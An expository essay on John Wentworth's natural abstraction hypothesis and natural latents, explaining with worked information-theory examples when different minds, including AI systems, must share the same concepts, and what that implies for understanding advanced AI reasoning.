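# Natural abstractions, alternative encodings, and predicting how an advanced AI system reasons

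## What it means for two minds to encode the same structure

Natural abstraction, a topic on the border between AI safety research and the philosophy of science, concerns whether different minds, human or artificial, learn the same concepts from the same world. The natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that they mostly do. Whether this is true affects how well people could understand, or even predict, the thinking of a machine more capable than they are.

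Classical electrodynamics, the theory of how electric charges push and pull on one another, can be described with different concepts that give the same predictions. One physicist can describe it using a field. A charge disturbs the field around it, and the disturbance travels outward and pushes the next charge. Another physicist can leave out the field and have the charges act on each other directly, across the distance between them. Richard Feynman, who had worked with both pictures, said in his 1965 Nobel lecture that theories built on different physical ideas may agree in all their predictions, in which case no experiment can tell them apart. But he added that they are "not psychologically identical", because someone who wants to go beyond the known theory will think of different changes to make depending on which picture they start from.

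A person and an AI system, or two AI systems, might also predict the world equally well but describe it to themselves in different ways. How far does the world force any capable mind to adopt the same useful concepts? If a machine did have our concepts, would it have to reason with them as we do, or could it pursue its goals by any of many different algorithms?

A bottle of gas contains more molecules than anyone could track, but an engineer needs only a few numbers, such as the temperature and the pressure, to predict whether the bottle will burst. Those numbers are an abstraction, a summary of a system that discards most of its detail and keeps what some class of predictions requires. Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of whatever in a chunk of the world is relevant "far away".

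In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that we infer rather than observe directly. Temperature is an example. We see the height of a mercury column or feel heat on the skin, and posit a temperature to explain why the two go together. A mind's ontology is the set of latent variables it uses to model the world. An encoding is the particular form in which it stores a piece of information, such as a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A neural network's representation of an input here means the pattern of internal activity that the input produces.

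### Four levels of sameness

The claim that two minds "have the same model of the world" can mean at least four things, which are easy to confuse. Each meaning below includes the ones before it.

1. Same predictions: the two minds assign the same probabilities to everything they can both observe.
2. Same information: each mind's latent variables are a function of the other's, so anyone who knows the value of one can work out the other. Variables related in this way are isomorphic.
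3. Same format: the two minds also store the information in the same encoding.
4. Same algorithm: they also carry out the same steps on it.

Two minds can make the same predictions from different information. Suppose a sealed box has a slot, a lamp and a whole number inside that starts at 1. Whenever someone feeds a whole number into the slot, the box multiplies its own number by it, and the lamp is on whenever the result is even. Ana and Ben both want to predict the lamp. Ana keeps track of the product, while Ben remembers only whether any even number has gone in. After a 6 and a 10, Ana remembers 60 and Ben remembers "yes". Both will always predict the lamp correctly, since a product is even exactly when at least one of its factors is, but nobody could recover 60 from Ben's "yes".

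Chloe also keeps the whole product. Ana writes 60 in binary, as 111100, while Chloe writes it as a product of primes, 2 × 2 × 3 × 5. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one such factorization, so either of them can convert to the other's notation without loss. They have the same information in different formats. Dan shares Ana's binary format but uses a different algorithm, multiplying by adding the number to itself over and over. To multiply by 1,000, he performs 999 additions. Ana uses the binary version of schoolbook long multiplication and needs five, because 1,000 in binary is 1111101000, which has six ones and so gives six shifted copies to add up.

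Differences in format can be trivial or very large. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit takes one multiplication and one addition. But if the box had a button that added 1 to its number, Ana could easily update her version, while Chloe would have to multiply her primes together, add 1, and factor the result from scratch. With big enough numbers she may never finish. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring, and the largest RSA challenge number that anyone has factored has 260 digits, as Cook reports in *New RSA number factored*. It is uncertain how long such problems will stay hard. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say publicly which (Anthropic, 2026). So two minds can hold exactly the same information, and one may be unable in practice to answer a question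 that the other answers easily.

The distinction between format and algorithm follows the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who called a format a "representation" in *The Philosophy and the Approach*. Marr pointed out that Arabic numerals make it easy to spot a power of 10 and hard to spot a power of 2, that binary reverses this, and that Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. He also observed that a fixed format usually still allows several algorithms for the same task. The four levels leave out hardware. A child adding on paper and a cash register may well be running the same algorithm on different hardware.

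Outside observers can sometimes tell which algorithm a system uses, because different algorithms fail in different ways under strain or when part of the input is missing. Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes, both based on the same theory of the task. Experiments on human perception gave evidence that the brain uses something like the second algorithm rather than the first.

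Feynman's lecture includes an example of how much the lower levels can matter. The physicist Slotnick had spent six months calculating how electrons scatter from neutrons in the special case where no momentum passes between them. Feynman used new methods to work out the general case in one evening, set the momentum transfer to zero, and got Slotnick's answer.

### Measuring shared information

The theorems in this field mostly concern when two minds that make the same predictions must also encode the same information. They rely on three ideas from information theory, and an example with two unreliable thermometers is enough to introduce them.

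Suppose the state of a room, T, is either hot or cold, with even odds. Two thermometers in the room give readings X₁ and X₂, each either "hot" or "cold". Each reading is right nine times out of ten, and their errors are independent.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits. The entropy of T is H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), summed over the possible values of T. It is 1 bit for even odds and 0 for a certainty.

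Conditional entropy, H(T|X₁), is the average uncertainty about T that remains after learning X₁. After a single reading the odds are nine to one, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Both readings together leave about 0.26 bits. They agree 82 times in 100, leaving little doubt, and disagree the other 18 times, which returns us to even odds. If H(Y|X) is zero, X settles Y completely, so Y is a function of X. Two variables are isomorphic when this holds in both directions, as it does for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If H(Y|X) is small but not zero, Y is nearly a function of X, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses H(Y|X) to measure how nearly. With thermometers that were right 999 times in 1,000, H(T|X₁) would drop to about 0.01 bits.

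The remaining idea is conditional independence. Each thermometer shows "hot" half the time, so if the readings were independent, both would show "hot" 25% of the time. They actually do so 41% of the time. But if you already know the room is hot, the first reading doesn't help you guess the second, and the chance that both show "hot" is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. T accounts for all of the correlation between the readings, so they are independent given T, or in symbols P(X₁, X₂|T) = P(X₁|T) P(X₂|T).

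Suppose Alice models the thermometers in this way, and Bob has never heard of temperature. In Bob's model, the first thermometer shows "hot" or "cold" at random, and the second matches it 82% of the time. Bob expects both to show "hot" with probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 41%, exactly as Alice does, and their models also give the same probability for every other combination of readings. Bob's only latent variable is the first reading, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that this choice is always available. Knowing the first reading still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's T. No amount of data from these two thermometers would give Alice or Bob a reason to prefer one model to the other.

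Bob's copying rule would no longer fit if there were a third thermometer. If the second and third each independently copied the first 82% of the time, they would agree with each other about 70% of the time, but they actually agree 82% of the time. Bob could fix his model with a more complicated copying rule, while Alice would only have to add the third thermometer to hers. This suggests that richer evidence favours some ontologies over others, though one toy case is only weak evidence.

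### Quine on theories that fit the same observations

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, raised the problem of Alice and Bob for science as a whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains the reasoning. A scientific theory implies testable generalizations, such as that a piece of metal expands whenever one heats it, but no collection of such generalizations implies the theory. Theoretical statements imply something observable only in large groups, so one can change a statement and compensate by changing others. A second theory might therefore imply exactly the same generalizations as the first. Quine called two such theories "empirically equivalent". The condition is severe because it covers all possible observations, past, present and future, even at places and times that nobody can reach, as De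 Haro (2021) explains in *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories*.

Some pairs of this kind only appear to conflict. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, and neither word occurs in any report of an observation, the new book fits the evidence as well as the original. It contradicts the original on page after page, but only the vocabulary has changed. Quine therefore proposed to count two formulations as a single theory if reinterpreting the terms of one can turn it into the other. This leaves the thesis that our whole system of the world has empirically equivalent alternatives that no reinterpretation can reconcile with it. On the scale of four levels, the altered textbook differs from the original only in format, whereas an irreconcilable alternative would share our system's predictions but not its information.

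De Haro notes that Thomas Barrett and Hans Halvorson think Quine's test is too easy to pass and prefer Clark Glymour's, which requires a translation in both directions. The definition of isomorphic variables has the same requirement.

Quine found no good example of irreconcilable alternatives and called it an "open question" whether any exist. The nearest example may be one from Henri Poincaré. In one theory, space is infinite and rigid bodies keep their size as they move. In the other, space is a finite sphere and everything shrinks as it moves away from the centre. No observation can decide between them, and the finite theory relies on a term, "centre of space", that has no counterpart in the infinite one. De Haro examines more modern candidates, the dualities of physics, in which a mapping turns one entire theory into another that can look very different. He concludes that dualities do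 not threaten a cautious belief in what science tells us.

This shortage of examples is less reassuring for minds than for science, because Quine was asking about complete systems of the world and all possible evidence. An animal, a person or a neural network has only a partial model and the evidence it has encountered so far, and De Haro grants that underdetermination by the evidence so far is "very common". An alternative model can also be easy to construct, as Bob's took one sentence to write down. Even if training makes an AI system predict well, good predictions alone cannot guarantee that it uses familiar concepts, for the reason Quine gave. Wentworth and Lorell start from this difficulty when they ask what would guarantee a translation between a human's concepts and a machine's.

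Something besides fit could still favor one of two theories that make the same predictions. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) recounts Glymour's argument that evidence may confirm one of two empirically equivalent theories better than the other. Simplicity might also favor one. A theory can be arbitrarily cumbersome and still match the predictions of an elegant one, and a mind with finite memory has good reason to avoid the cumbersome ones. The dispute is over how far such pressures determine which theory a mind adopts.

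According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world has summaries good enough that most capable minds will converge on roughly the same ones. Theorems about "natural latents", a special class of latent variables, give conditions under which one mind's concept must be recoverable from another's. *Abstractions are not Natural* defends the opposing view that concepts depend on the observer, so minds with different senses or purposes may form different concepts of the same world. A third possible view is that capable minds will share their concepts but may still reason differently, because many different algorithms for consequentialist reasoning (choosing actions by predicting their outcomes and ranking those outcomes) could run on the same concepts.

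## The view that capable minds converge on the same abstractions

Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) as three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary holds everything about the system that matters far away from it.
2. Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and speech.
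3. Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.

He hopes to prove theorems about convergence, but considers the overall hypothesis mainly an empirical claim. It interests him because people want things like trees, cars and each other's company, and rarely care where any particular electron is. A machine with the same concepts would be much easier to give a goal to, and people could hope to find those concepts by looking inside it.

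Convergence itself bundles several claims, and someone could accept some of them and reject others.

- Minds draw on a common stock. Each mind tracks some part of the same small body of information, and nearly all minds ignore everything else. One engineer may track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but nobody tracks the jiggling of one atom inside it.
- The stock comes in separate pieces. There are gaps between concepts, so they do not shade into one another.
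- Any sufficiently general mind can learn any piece. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they acquire one soon after they first meet it.
- Humans and machine-learning systems are both among the minds in question.

Wentworth has not settled exactly which minds the claim covers. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he suggests that the answer involves limited computation and evolution, counting the training of neural networks as a kind of evolution. He also insists that the claim is about internal structure, so two systems would not satisfy it just by making the same predictions.

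In the same comments, John Maxwell distinguishes two hypotheses, of which he believes only the second. The unique abstraction hypothesis is that there is one right set of abstractions, so a capable machine would use the same ones we do. The useful abstraction hypothesis is that there are a limited number of good abstractions, and a machine that collected enough of them would probably have ours among them.

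Wentworth also argues from science. Billions of things might conceivably affect the speed of a sled, including the phase of the moon, yet about a dozen variables are enough to predict it. He argues that science could not work as it does unless short summaries like this were common. Maxwell replies that this supports only the useful hypothesis, because a good summary need not be the only one. The existence of rival schools within a science suggests that it often isn't. He adds that the social sciences, which may be the closest model for human values, have had less success finding short summaries.

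### Why most detail stops mattering

Wentworth's standard example, repeated in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas whose molecules bounce around in a sealed box. Whenever two molecules collide, any error in an observer's estimate of their motion grows, because a slightly different angle of impact sends them in very different directions. Suppose each collision multiplies the error by ten. After thirty collisions, an observer whose initial error was one part in 10³⁰ would have no idea which way a molecule was going. A molecule of ordinary air collides that many times in about four billionths of a second.

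Collisions do not change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. After a moment, only those three numbers are useful for predicting the motion of the gas. Wentworth points out that this is true for any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligence, however its mind works, because the chaos is in the gas. This makes the gas a very strong case for a unique abstraction.

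Noise has a similar effect in other systems. The molecules in a resistor move in complicated ways, but the jostling of everything between them and the rest of the circuit drowns out their individual motions, so only the relation between voltage and current affects components elsewhere. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the angle through which the gear has turned.

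### The telephone theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth generalizes from these cases by comparing the world to a game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line.

Suppose the message is a single "yes" or "no", and each player mishears it one time in ten. The original message carries 1 bit, and about 0.53 bits remain after one whisper. After ten whispers, about 0.008 bits remain, and the last player guesses the message correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Better hearing only delays the loss. If each player mishears one time in a thousand, the message is about as degraded after a thousand whispers.

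The theorem is that when information passes through a long enough chain of steps, each depending only on the one before, it is lost unless the later steps conserve it almost perfectly. Any information that survives must be carried by a quantity that stays the same from one step to the next. In a game of telephone, for example, if the players garble the words but always get the length of the message right, the length will reach the last player.

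The proof uses mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. The mutual information between the original message and the latest whisper can never rise, because each player learns about the original only from the previous whisper. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must eventually level off, after which each further step loses almost nothing.

In the physical world, the players are the layers of matter between a thing and whatever it affects. If you try to measure a toaster's temperature from across the kitchen, the layers of air in between carry the information. For the gas, each player is the state of the whole box at a given moment, and the conserved quantities carry over from one moment to the next.

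Information can also be preserved across many noisy copies. Suppose you cut two pieces of string to match a first piece, then two to match each of those, and so on, discarding the old pieces each round and typically erring by 1 mm per cut. After twenty rounds you have about a million pieces. A typical piece is off by 4 or 5 mm, but their average is off by only about 1 mm, and further rounds hardly change the average. DNA is a biological example. Wentworth remarks in the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that if only one tree were left in the world, much of its DNA sequence would carry no information about anything far away. Because there are many similar trees, their shared sequence is informative in many places and could be a natural abstraction. Wentworth's later theorems about natural latents rely on this kind of redundancy.

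A reader who reviewed *The Telephone Theorem* called the mathematics "pretty tautological", since it amounts to saying that information can't be lost forever. Other arguments are still needed, because the theorem doesn't imply that the surviving information is small. A computer file copied without errors, for example, arrives complete. The theorem also concerns the limit of ever greater distance, while most useful concepts matter only at intermediate distances, as a gear's speed matters across the room but not in another galaxy.

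How much information survives is therefore an empirical question. A summary in the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a simulation in which Wentworth built a random network of variables that influence their neighbours, and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. The information in one region that was relevant to the other had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. This result supports abstractability in an artificial world, but the simulation could not test human compatibility because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

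The argument extends from physics to minds because most goals concern distant things. In AXRP's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth argues that anyone trying to affect something far away can do so only through the information that persists over that distance. A diver who wants to breathe from a tank of air and a saboteur who wants to burst it both need to know its pressure.

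Goals can still matter when more information survives than a mind can hold. One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that goals do not affect the best way to compress data without loss, but they do affect what is best to keep when some of the data must be discarded. Wentworth accepts that goals affect which concepts a mind uses. For example, an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree. But he claims that minds choose their concepts from a fixed set, and that their goals do not add to it.

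### Why the concepts have to be separate

The telephone theorem does not supply a list of separate abstractions for minds to choose from. The speed and temperature of a gear both matter at a distance, so any quantity calculated from them can matter too. A mind could track the speed times the temperature, the speed times the square of the temperature, or more generally ωᵅTᵝ, where ω is the speed, T is the temperature, and α and β are any numbers.

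These blends are different concepts. A mind that tracked only the product of speed and temperature could not distinguish a gear turning ten times a second at 300 kelvin from one turning five times a second at 600 kelvin. A mind that tracked both the product and the ratio could work out the speed and the temperature, so it would have the same information we do in an unusual format. If each mind used its own blend, all of them would draw on the same surviving information but might still have no concept in common.

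A plausible reason to prefer the plain quantities is that other objects respond to them separately. The next gear responds to speed, and a hand on the metal responds to temperature. The product predicts neither response. But this argument only covers gears, and trees, money and friendship would need a similar argument.

Wentworth expects natural concepts to be separated from one another in general. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he says that a mind may or may not use the concept of a tree, but that no other natural concept lies arbitrarily close to it. One culture may distinguish seventeen kinds of snow where another has a single word, but each of the seventeen will still be distinct. If he is right, a rough description is enough to identify a concept, because no other natural concept is close enough to be confused with it. People who define "tree" slightly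 differently could still have the same concept, since a definition is only an attempt to describe it.

Another commenter doubted this because the best way to compress a picture changes smoothly as the requirements change. They suggested that concepts might likewise change smoothly with a mind's values, senses and training. Wentworth answered with the example of a scatter of points that form six clumps. Different clustering algorithms put the edges of the clumps in slightly different places. Some find all six and others merge them into three columns or two rows, but none find something halfway between six clumps and one.

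This answer works where things fall into distinct clusters, as trees and rocks do, with little in between. Hills and mountains blend into each other, so a mind could draw the line between them almost anywhere. Even the clustered picture can be divided into six, three or two groups, which fits the useful hypothesis better than the unique one. Maxwell raises a related difficulty about how much a summary should include. Energy, volume and the number of molecules predict a gas well, but checking for air currents in the box would improve the predictions a little. He suggests asking how much each extra variable improves the predictions, and warns that there may be no obvious point at which to stop adding them.

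### The cost of doing without them

Replying to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth grants that a mind could ignore natural abstractions altogether, but claims that reasoning both efficiently and correctly requires them. A mind could instead simulate the world particle by particle or learn from exponentially more data, but either would take far more resources. It could also save effort by using a concept that doesn't fit the world, but it would then make wrong predictions.

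Abstraction greatly reduces the number of variables an observer has to track. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and tracking each one would take three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of an apple, which has roughly 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, though a handful of variables such as position and momentum are often enough. All computation uses physical resources, so even a very powerful system has a reason to economize.

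So I don't expect any real machine to do without abstractions. But the argument gives no reason to favor one accurate, easily computed summary over another that takes about the same amount of computation, so it supports only the useful hypothesis. For example, the versions of electrodynamics with and without a field both take far less computation than tracking every particle in the apparatus.

Good performance does not guarantee shared structure. Wentworth said on AXRP that a system could behave optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs, with what looks like pure noise in between. He expects natural abstractions to come from a preference for strategies that keep working when the data or the system's internal settings change slightly. Whether training favors such strategies, and how strongly, are separate questions.

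### Learning a word from one example

Wentworth's other main argument starts from the fact that a small child can learn the word "apple" after seeing one or two apples. This is surprising given how many things "apple" might have meant.

A picture made of four dots, each black or white, has 16 possible versions. A rule for using a word assigns "yes" or "no" to each version, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. If all the rules are equally plausible, each labelled picture rules out half of those remaining, and a learner needs to see all 16 pictures to find the right rule. With a million dots, the learner would need 2 to the power of 1,000,000 labelled pictures, far more than any child sees when learning a word like "apple".

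Children must therefore begin with strong expectations about what words can mean. If a child has sorted the world into objects and kinds before hearing a word, a parent only has to label one of them. Natural abstractions would explain where those kinds come from, and the gaps between kinds would explain why one example is usually enough to teach a word.

Some direct evidence suggests that people categorize things similarly. One commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* cites an experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues (2011), who recorded brain activity while people read the names of tools and dwellings or looked at drawings of them. They trained a program on the word-reading activity of all but one participant, then used it to classify the remaining participant's brain activity during the drawings. It did so reliably for 8 of the 12 participants.

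But parents and children have the same kind of brain. The speed of word learning shows that humans share a short list of candidate meanings, and that list could come from the world, from human biology or from both. To show that it comes from the world, we would want to see the same quick learning in a mind with a very different design. The argument from children makes the useful hypothesis more plausible for machines, but on its own it does not establish even that hypothesis.

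### One full summary, learned in parts

The unique and useful hypotheses can both be true if they describe different things. All the information about a system that survives at a distance forms one full summary, which depends on the system and not on the observer. Which parts of that summary a mind learns depends on its senses, needs and memory. Wentworth gives a version of this idea in *The Telephone Theorem*, where a "global ontology" includes all the natural abstractions in an environment and each agent's ontology is an estimate of some subset of it.

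This allows for people who have no concept of snow, but it also makes uniqueness a weaker guarantee. Two minds might learn parts that do not overlap, like the engineer who tracks only the gear's speed and the one who tracks only its temperature. They will come to share concepts only if general minds go on to learn the parts they are missing.

Wentworth thinks capable minds converge on the same abstractions. In his reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, he says that a fully general and capable agent needs nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment, though it may learn some of them as it goes. For example, humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Narrower or weaker agents will use smaller subsets, which overlap less if the agents have different senses or goals. He says the hypothesis would be false if capable, general-purpose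 agents failed to converge because they had different goals or had developed under different pressures.

A human might still be unable to hold some of a more capable mind's concepts in their head. For example, no one can hold the full range of DNA sequences found in trees, but Wentworth notes that we can refer to it, reason about it and work out how to estimate it.

A shared summary also doesn't determine the format in which minds represent it. *The Plan* lists this as an open problem and says that the existing theory explains a lot about which information minds need to pass around, but much less about how they should represent it.

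*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* offers a more modest explanation of why minds might agree. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have different ancestors but similar bodies, because all of them needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same water but look very different, partly because they have no spine. On this account, minds converge when they learn from similar environments under similar pressures, and may diverge when their design or training changes. If two similar learners shared a concept, that would then be weak evidence that any mind learning about the world would need it.

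One reply in the comments is that the pressures that matter are close to universal, since any mind benefits from predicting well and from saving time and memory. If those two pressures are enough to produce a concept, the modest hypothesis and Wentworth's imply nearly the same forecast about advanced AI. But if a concept also depends on having a certain kind of body, upbringing or training data, a machine could predict the world accurately and efficiently without forming it.

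## Natural latents: when one mind's concept must exist in another's

A machine could predict the world as well as we do and still lack some of our concepts. But for certain concepts, a good predictor must hold the information the concept carries, even if it never uses the concept. Wentworth and Lorell prove which concepts these are. They ask what conditions Alice's latent variable must satisfy for her to know, without examining Bob's internal model, that his latent variable determines hers.

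### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a printer picks one of four colours at random (red, orange, green or blue) and prints two tickets in that colour, each with its own random serial number. Alice and Bob have both seen many such pairs. Let X₁ be everything about the first ticket and X₂ everything about the second.

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob divide their evidence into the same two pieces, and that they give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. They may disagree about everything else in the world. Each of them also needs a latent variable that fully explains why the tickets are related. Formally, a variable M mediates between the tickets if they are independent once we know M:

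P(X₁, X₂|M) = P(X₁|M) P(X₂|M)

The colour mediates because two tickets of a known colour differ only in their serial numbers, which are unrelated. In an earlier presentation, Wentworth and Lorell compare a mediator to a pipe between the observables, since information can pass from one to the other only through it.

A variable R is redundant if either ticket alone is enough to work it out. That is, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, or equivalently, H(R|X₁) and H(R|X₂) are both zero. The colour is also redundant. A natural latent is a variable that is both a mediator and redundant.

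| Variable | Mediates between the tickets? | Readable from either ticket alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the colour is warm or cool | No | Yes |
| The colour | Yes | Yes |
| The colour and the first serial number | Yes | No |

"Warm or cool" contains too little information to mediate between the tickets. If we know only that the colour is warm, seeing a red first ticket still lets us infer that the second is red and not orange. Adding the first ticket's serial number to the colour preserves mediation, but we can't determine that number from the second ticket.

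### Why a mediator settles anything redundant

The central theorem is that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant, then R is a function of M.

The exact case has a short proof. Fix any value m that M can take, and let p be the probability, given m, that R has some particular value r. Since R can be read off either ticket, the events f₁(X₁) = r and f₂(X₂) = r each happen exactly when R = r. Each therefore has probability p given m, and so does the event that both happen. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given m, so the probability that both happen is also p × p. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. Since this holds for every r, m determines R.

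Once we know m, the tickets are independent of each other. If they still always give the same value for R, then m must determine R.

Three results about natural latents follow at once:

1. Minimality: a natural latent is a function of every mediator. Bob can keep track of whatever he likes in addition to the colour, but if his latent explains why the tickets match, it contains the colour.
2. Maximality: every redundant variable is a function of the natural latent. Anything that both tickets reveal, such as whether the colour is warm, follows from the colour.
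3. Isomorphism: any two natural latents over the same observables are functions of each other.

If Alice's latent is natural, minimality guarantees that it is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether a concept will carry over to a theory that replaces their current one. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory explains everything that connects those parts, any natural latent over them must be recoverable from the new theory's terms.

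Alice gets this guarantee only if her latent is redundant. Bob could use the first ticket as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Once we know X₁, we can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used the second ticket, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

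*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* extends this trick to more observables. Bob can take all but one of them as his latent, so the remaining observables must still determine Alice's concept when any one is left out. The argument assumes that Alice's latent mediates. Without this assumption, she could pick a constant, such as "these are tickets", which is a function of anything Bob might use but gives her no information.

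### Allowing for small errors

Real observables seldom satisfy these conditions exactly, so the theorem would be of little use if it did not tolerate errors. The redundancy errors are H(R|X₁) and H(R|X₂), the doubt about R that remains after seeing one observable. The mediation error, I(X₁; X₂|M), is the mutual information that the observables still have once we know M. The doubt about R that remains after learning M is at most the sum of the three:

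H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂)

To see why, suppose we know M and then learn X₂. At most H(R|X₂) bits of uncertainty about R can remain, so learning X₂ must have removed the rest. Information about X₁ can account for at most I(X₁; X₂|M) bits of that reduction, and information about any part of R that X₁ doesn't determine can account for at most H(R|X₁) bits.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which here means whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

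The two batches of flips are X₁ and X₂. The bias mediates between them exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. The first batch determines Carol's first median, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. If we use 0.058 for both redundancy errors, then by the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median. Since one of those errors is zero, we can tighten the bound to 0.058 bits.

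A rough calculation gives about the same number. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens 6% of the time and leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty, for an average of about 0.06 bits. The two medians will agree about 98 times in 100.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies anything more tangible, such as a rule for guessing R that is nearly always right. Such a rule does exist for variables with finitely many values, because a standard inequality shows that the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. A bound of 0.12 bits therefore means an error rate of at most 6%.

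The approximate theorem also explains why Bob could model two thermometers, each right nine times in ten, without any notion of temperature. A single reading leaves too much doubt about the temperature for the temperature to be redundant. If the room instead has two banks of 25 such thermometers each, the majority in a bank is wrong only about once in six million times, which leaves less than 0.00001 bits of doubt. Bob can still take the first bank's readings as his latent and never think about temperature, but anyone who knew his latent could tell whether the room was hot.

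Temperature in a gas works the same way on a much larger scale. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and someone who could measure them all could determine the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree. Any other cubic millimetre in the box would give almost exactly the same temperature, so temperature is very nearly redundant. It also mediates, because chaotic collisions erase any other connection between the molecules in one place and those some distance away.

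A similar result holds for a single system at two different times. If one part of its state stays the same while chaos scrambles the rest, the unchanged part is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states. This result connects natural latents to the conserved quantities of the telephone theorem.

### When there is no natural latent

Alice may have no natural latent available. An exact one exists only if some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂, and the observables are independent given that feature. The tickets meet both conditions by design, but even a rare misprint would rule out an exact natural latent.

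*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* describes a fair coin toss and a copy of its result, where a fresh toss replaces the copy one time in a hundred. The two share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but an observer who sees only one of them can't name any feature that is certain to match the other, apart from features that never vary.

The same post connects natural latents to two older measures of what a pair of variables have in common. Gács and Körner's measure (1973) is the size of the largest variable that can be extracted with certainty from either one alone. Wyner's (1975) is the size of the smallest variable that explains their whole correlation. The mutual information always lies between the two, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal. For a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, Gács and Körner's measure is 0 bits, the mutual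 information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.873 bits, so no exact natural latent exists.

Exact natural latents are therefore rare, so it matters how good approximate ones can be. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* answers this for two observables with a joint Gaussian distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve. If the latent fully explains their correlation, each observable leaves some uncertainty about the latent that the other would remove. This uncertainty grows toward half a bit per observable as the two become more alike, but is zero when they are identical. Leaving a little of the correlation unexplained can greatly reduce the uncertainty, by 40% in one of the post's examples, where 7% is left unexplained. But for almost identical observables, the larger of the two errors, unexplained correlation and remaining uncertainty, can't be brought below about a fifth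 of a bit.

The bias of a die behaves similarly. Wentworth and Lorell offer it as an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the second 500. But however long the runs are, a second run of equal length doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds about half a bit of information about the bias.

These floors matter less than they might seem to. Longer runs share more bits about the bias, so half a bit becomes a smaller part of the total. The *Introduction* to the Gaussian results also concedes that the real world isn't even approximately Gaussian. Still, for noisy observables that share only a bit or two, a fifth of a bit is a substantial error, and there may be no useful shared concept.

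### Latents that neither observation settles

The natural latents described so far are deterministic, because each observable alone determines their value. Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker kind of redundancy. A stochastic natural latent is a mediator for which, once we know either observable, the other gives no further information about the mediator's value. Neither observable has to determine that value.

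One reader gave the example of a foggy mirror and goose pimples. Suppose both appear when the temperature drops below about the same point. Once we know the mirror is foggy, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature from goose pimples, but we still don't know its exact value. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent. The corresponding deterministic latent is whether it is cold enough for fog and goose pimples, which we can tell from either the mirror or the skin.

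Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, since a researcher only has to look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. But they give a weaker guarantee. Alice's latent could combine the colour of the tickets with the result of a coin toss and still be a stochastic natural latent, though Bob would have no way to know how the coin landed. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell could therefore guarantee only that Bob's latent gives the probability of each value of Alice's.

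They hoped to show that requiring a latent to be deterministic loses little. This is easy to show if the conditions hold exactly, because the tickets' colour is still present alongside Alice's coin toss. The difficult question was whether a nearly perfect stochastic latent always implies the existence of a nearly perfect deterministic one. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof and, four months later, posted their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (August 2025).

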